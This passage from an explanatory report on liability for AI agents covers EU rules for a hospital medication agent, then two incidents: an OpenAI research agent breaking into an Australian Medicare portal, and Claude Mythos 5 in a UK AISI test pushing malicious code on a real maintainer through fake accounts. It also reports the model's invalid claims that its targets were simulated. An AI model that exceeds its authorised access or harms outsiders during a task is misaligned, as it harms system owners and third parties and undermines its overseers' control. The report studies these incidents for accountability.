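| Delegation record allowing the agent to close cases alone | That the hospital knew nobody would recheck them | The patient and the clinician, against the hospital |
| Log of the agent's decisions | Which version closed the case, and on what information | The patient, or the supplier if the log shows that the hospital had changed the settings |

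Under the directive, only individuals can claim, not companies or public bodies. They can claim only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, with exceptions for professional property and data. The directive would not cover the extra money Moffatt paid for tickets.

### Suppliers, hospitals and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, divides duties between two parties. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. On the ward, the supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Software that informs treatment decisions is usually a medical device that an outside body must assess. When it is, the Act treats it as high-risk.

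The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, build in automatic logging, write instructions for use and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the instructions, monitor the system and, if it appears dangerous, tell the provider and stop using it. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could prove with a signature that it had appointed an overseer, but a rota showing 90 seconds per patient would be evidence that the overseer lacked support. A hospital that substantially modified the medication agent, for instance by retraining it, could take on the provider's duties as well.

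For AI in medical devices, these duties start in August 2027 at the earliest, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028. Even then the Act will not entitle the patient to compensation, but it will help indirectly. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it finds a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

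The time limits in the two laws do not match. A deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other rules require longer, while the patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may therefore destroy the best evidence that it or the patient has.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims based on fault, such as a claim that the hospital was careless not to recheck closed cases. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. A patient who sues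 the hospital therefore depends on national law and may have to prove the causal link from records the hospital holds.

### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

Product liability starts when a product reaches the market or enters service. The two incidents below happened before that, during training and testing. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about which category covers an AI agent with access to the live internet. Fortune (2026) reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose other incidents with its agents, though the AI Act might.

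OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026 the agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawn from documents tabled in parliament, shows how slowly the news travelled:

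- By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it during a review of past runs.
- On 10 September, another 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare. It used an address for tip-offs from the public.
- Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. The parties' roles were roughly these:

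| Party | Duty | Contribution | Account given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Research medical spending | Broke into the portal | None; OpenAI's records are the evidence |
| OpenAI | Keep its models out of other people's systems, and tell the owners if it fails | Ran the agent without the safeguards of its public models, and delayed the warning | A late email, a public apology and testimony to parliament |
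| Services Australia | Secure the portal and read security reports | Left a weakness in the portal and was slow to see the email | Emails and messages tabled in parliament |
| Rest of the government | Coordinate the response | Had procedures designed for malicious attacks | A published review |

The stated goal was harmless, but it described the task without specifying the means. Breaking into the portal served the goal, so it might have qualified as a subgoal in KAOS, as might the log-analysis agent's scanning.

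The failure is easier to locate in the authority granted. Services Australia, the owner in Secure Tropos's terms, had given no permission to use the non-public data, so OpenAI had none to pass on. OpenAI accepts in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to". Information Age's entry for 19 June doesn't mention whether OpenAI had told the agent to stay out of non-public systems. The agent broke a rule if OpenAI had given that instruction; otherwise, OpenAI had left the rule out.

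An assumption about the environment also failed. The portal was supposed to give the public only public statistics, but according to OpenAI's email, its server could be made to carry out instructions sent through the public interface. This explains how the agent got in, but not why it tried. Learned behaviour is a plausible reason, because the agent had already failed at one agency and carried on at another. The wider pattern also suggests learned behaviour. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI confirms that its agents accessed data in at least five Australian government websites, and it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. One badly worded task can't account for so many incidents, but missing safeguards might, and the incidents alone aren't enough to distinguish that cause from learned behaviour.

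Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. OpenAI therefore held the decisive log and also had the most to lose from it. By early October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for other cases, an amount few victims could afford if they had to do the search themselves.

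The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the official review, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*. The review finds that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate and that the government's own procedures weren't designed to recognise this kind of incident. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

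It is still unclear whether anyone broke the law. In late September, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the government would pursue criminal charges if possible but had not determined who was legally responsible. In November, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

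Hacking offences may be difficult to apply because they usually require a person who knew that the access was unauthorised. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the review's suggestion of a new "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, wants to rule out the excuse that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Under such an offence, written limits on an AI agent would help the company only if it could show that it had enforced them.

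### A security test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it tested whether Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and that the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

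The published counts don't quite match. AISI's *Incident Report* from August reports 122 runs of one challenge across several models, with unsanctioned action in ten of the runs. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 122 attempts on two challenges and 19 instances. The figures may count different things, and they can't be used to compare Mythos 5 with the other models.

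AISI designed the test, so it had a duty to contain whatever the model did. AISI (2026) accepts this in its October account, which states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic trained the model and was responsible for how it behaved with its safeguards off. The maintainer took no part in the test and had no duty to anyone in it, but still had to deal with the attack.

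AISI discovered the problem on 28 July from unusual data transfers, contained it within about an hour, and published its first report a week later. OpenAI sent its first email at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach. AISI's job was easier because it caught its incident while the test was still running, but the comparison suggests that an organisation can give an account before it fully understands an incident.

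The model's task was to get data from a simulated network, and the whole exercise was supposed to take place inside the simulation, but the model had access to the whole internet. Tomašev and colleagues' rule of passing on only the permissions a task needs would have kept the attack away from real people, unless the exercise required outside access. AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on by default. It had also relied on the model's training, rather than written instructions, to set limits. Cyber Daily quotes its explanation that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training, meaning training to act as people intend. In van Lamsweerde's terms, this was a false expectation about the environment.

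It is harder to assess what the model believed about its environment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. This mistaken belief does not seem to be the whole cause of the attacks, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

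This is strong but not conclusive evidence that learned behaviour contributed. The targets in the replays really were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that testers should still treat such conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure. That seems sensible, because the model had given similar reasons when the people were real.

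The replays also show the limits of logs as evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep certain records for investigators, and notes that a model's written reasoning can help identify an incident's cause. In this case, the reasoning contained justifications that didn't hold up, and an investigator who believed it would have blamed a misunderstanding about the environment. The record of what the model did was more reliable than its explanation, and repeated experiments were more informative than either.

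AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives better training and greater awareness of being tested as the possible explanations. A buyer needs to know which is right. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a hospital can't use the results to predict how the model will behave on a ward. It is also uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised in July that it was acting against real people.

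No court has had to decide who would have paid if the maintainer had accepted the code and it had harmed users. In a Californian case, AB 316 would stop both Anthropic, as developer, and AISI, as user, from blaming the model's autonomy, although AISI might claim immunity as part of a foreign government. Each could still argue that the other was at fault. The most useful document would then be a record of who agreed to combine open internet access with disabled safeguards, and what each of them knew about the model at the time.
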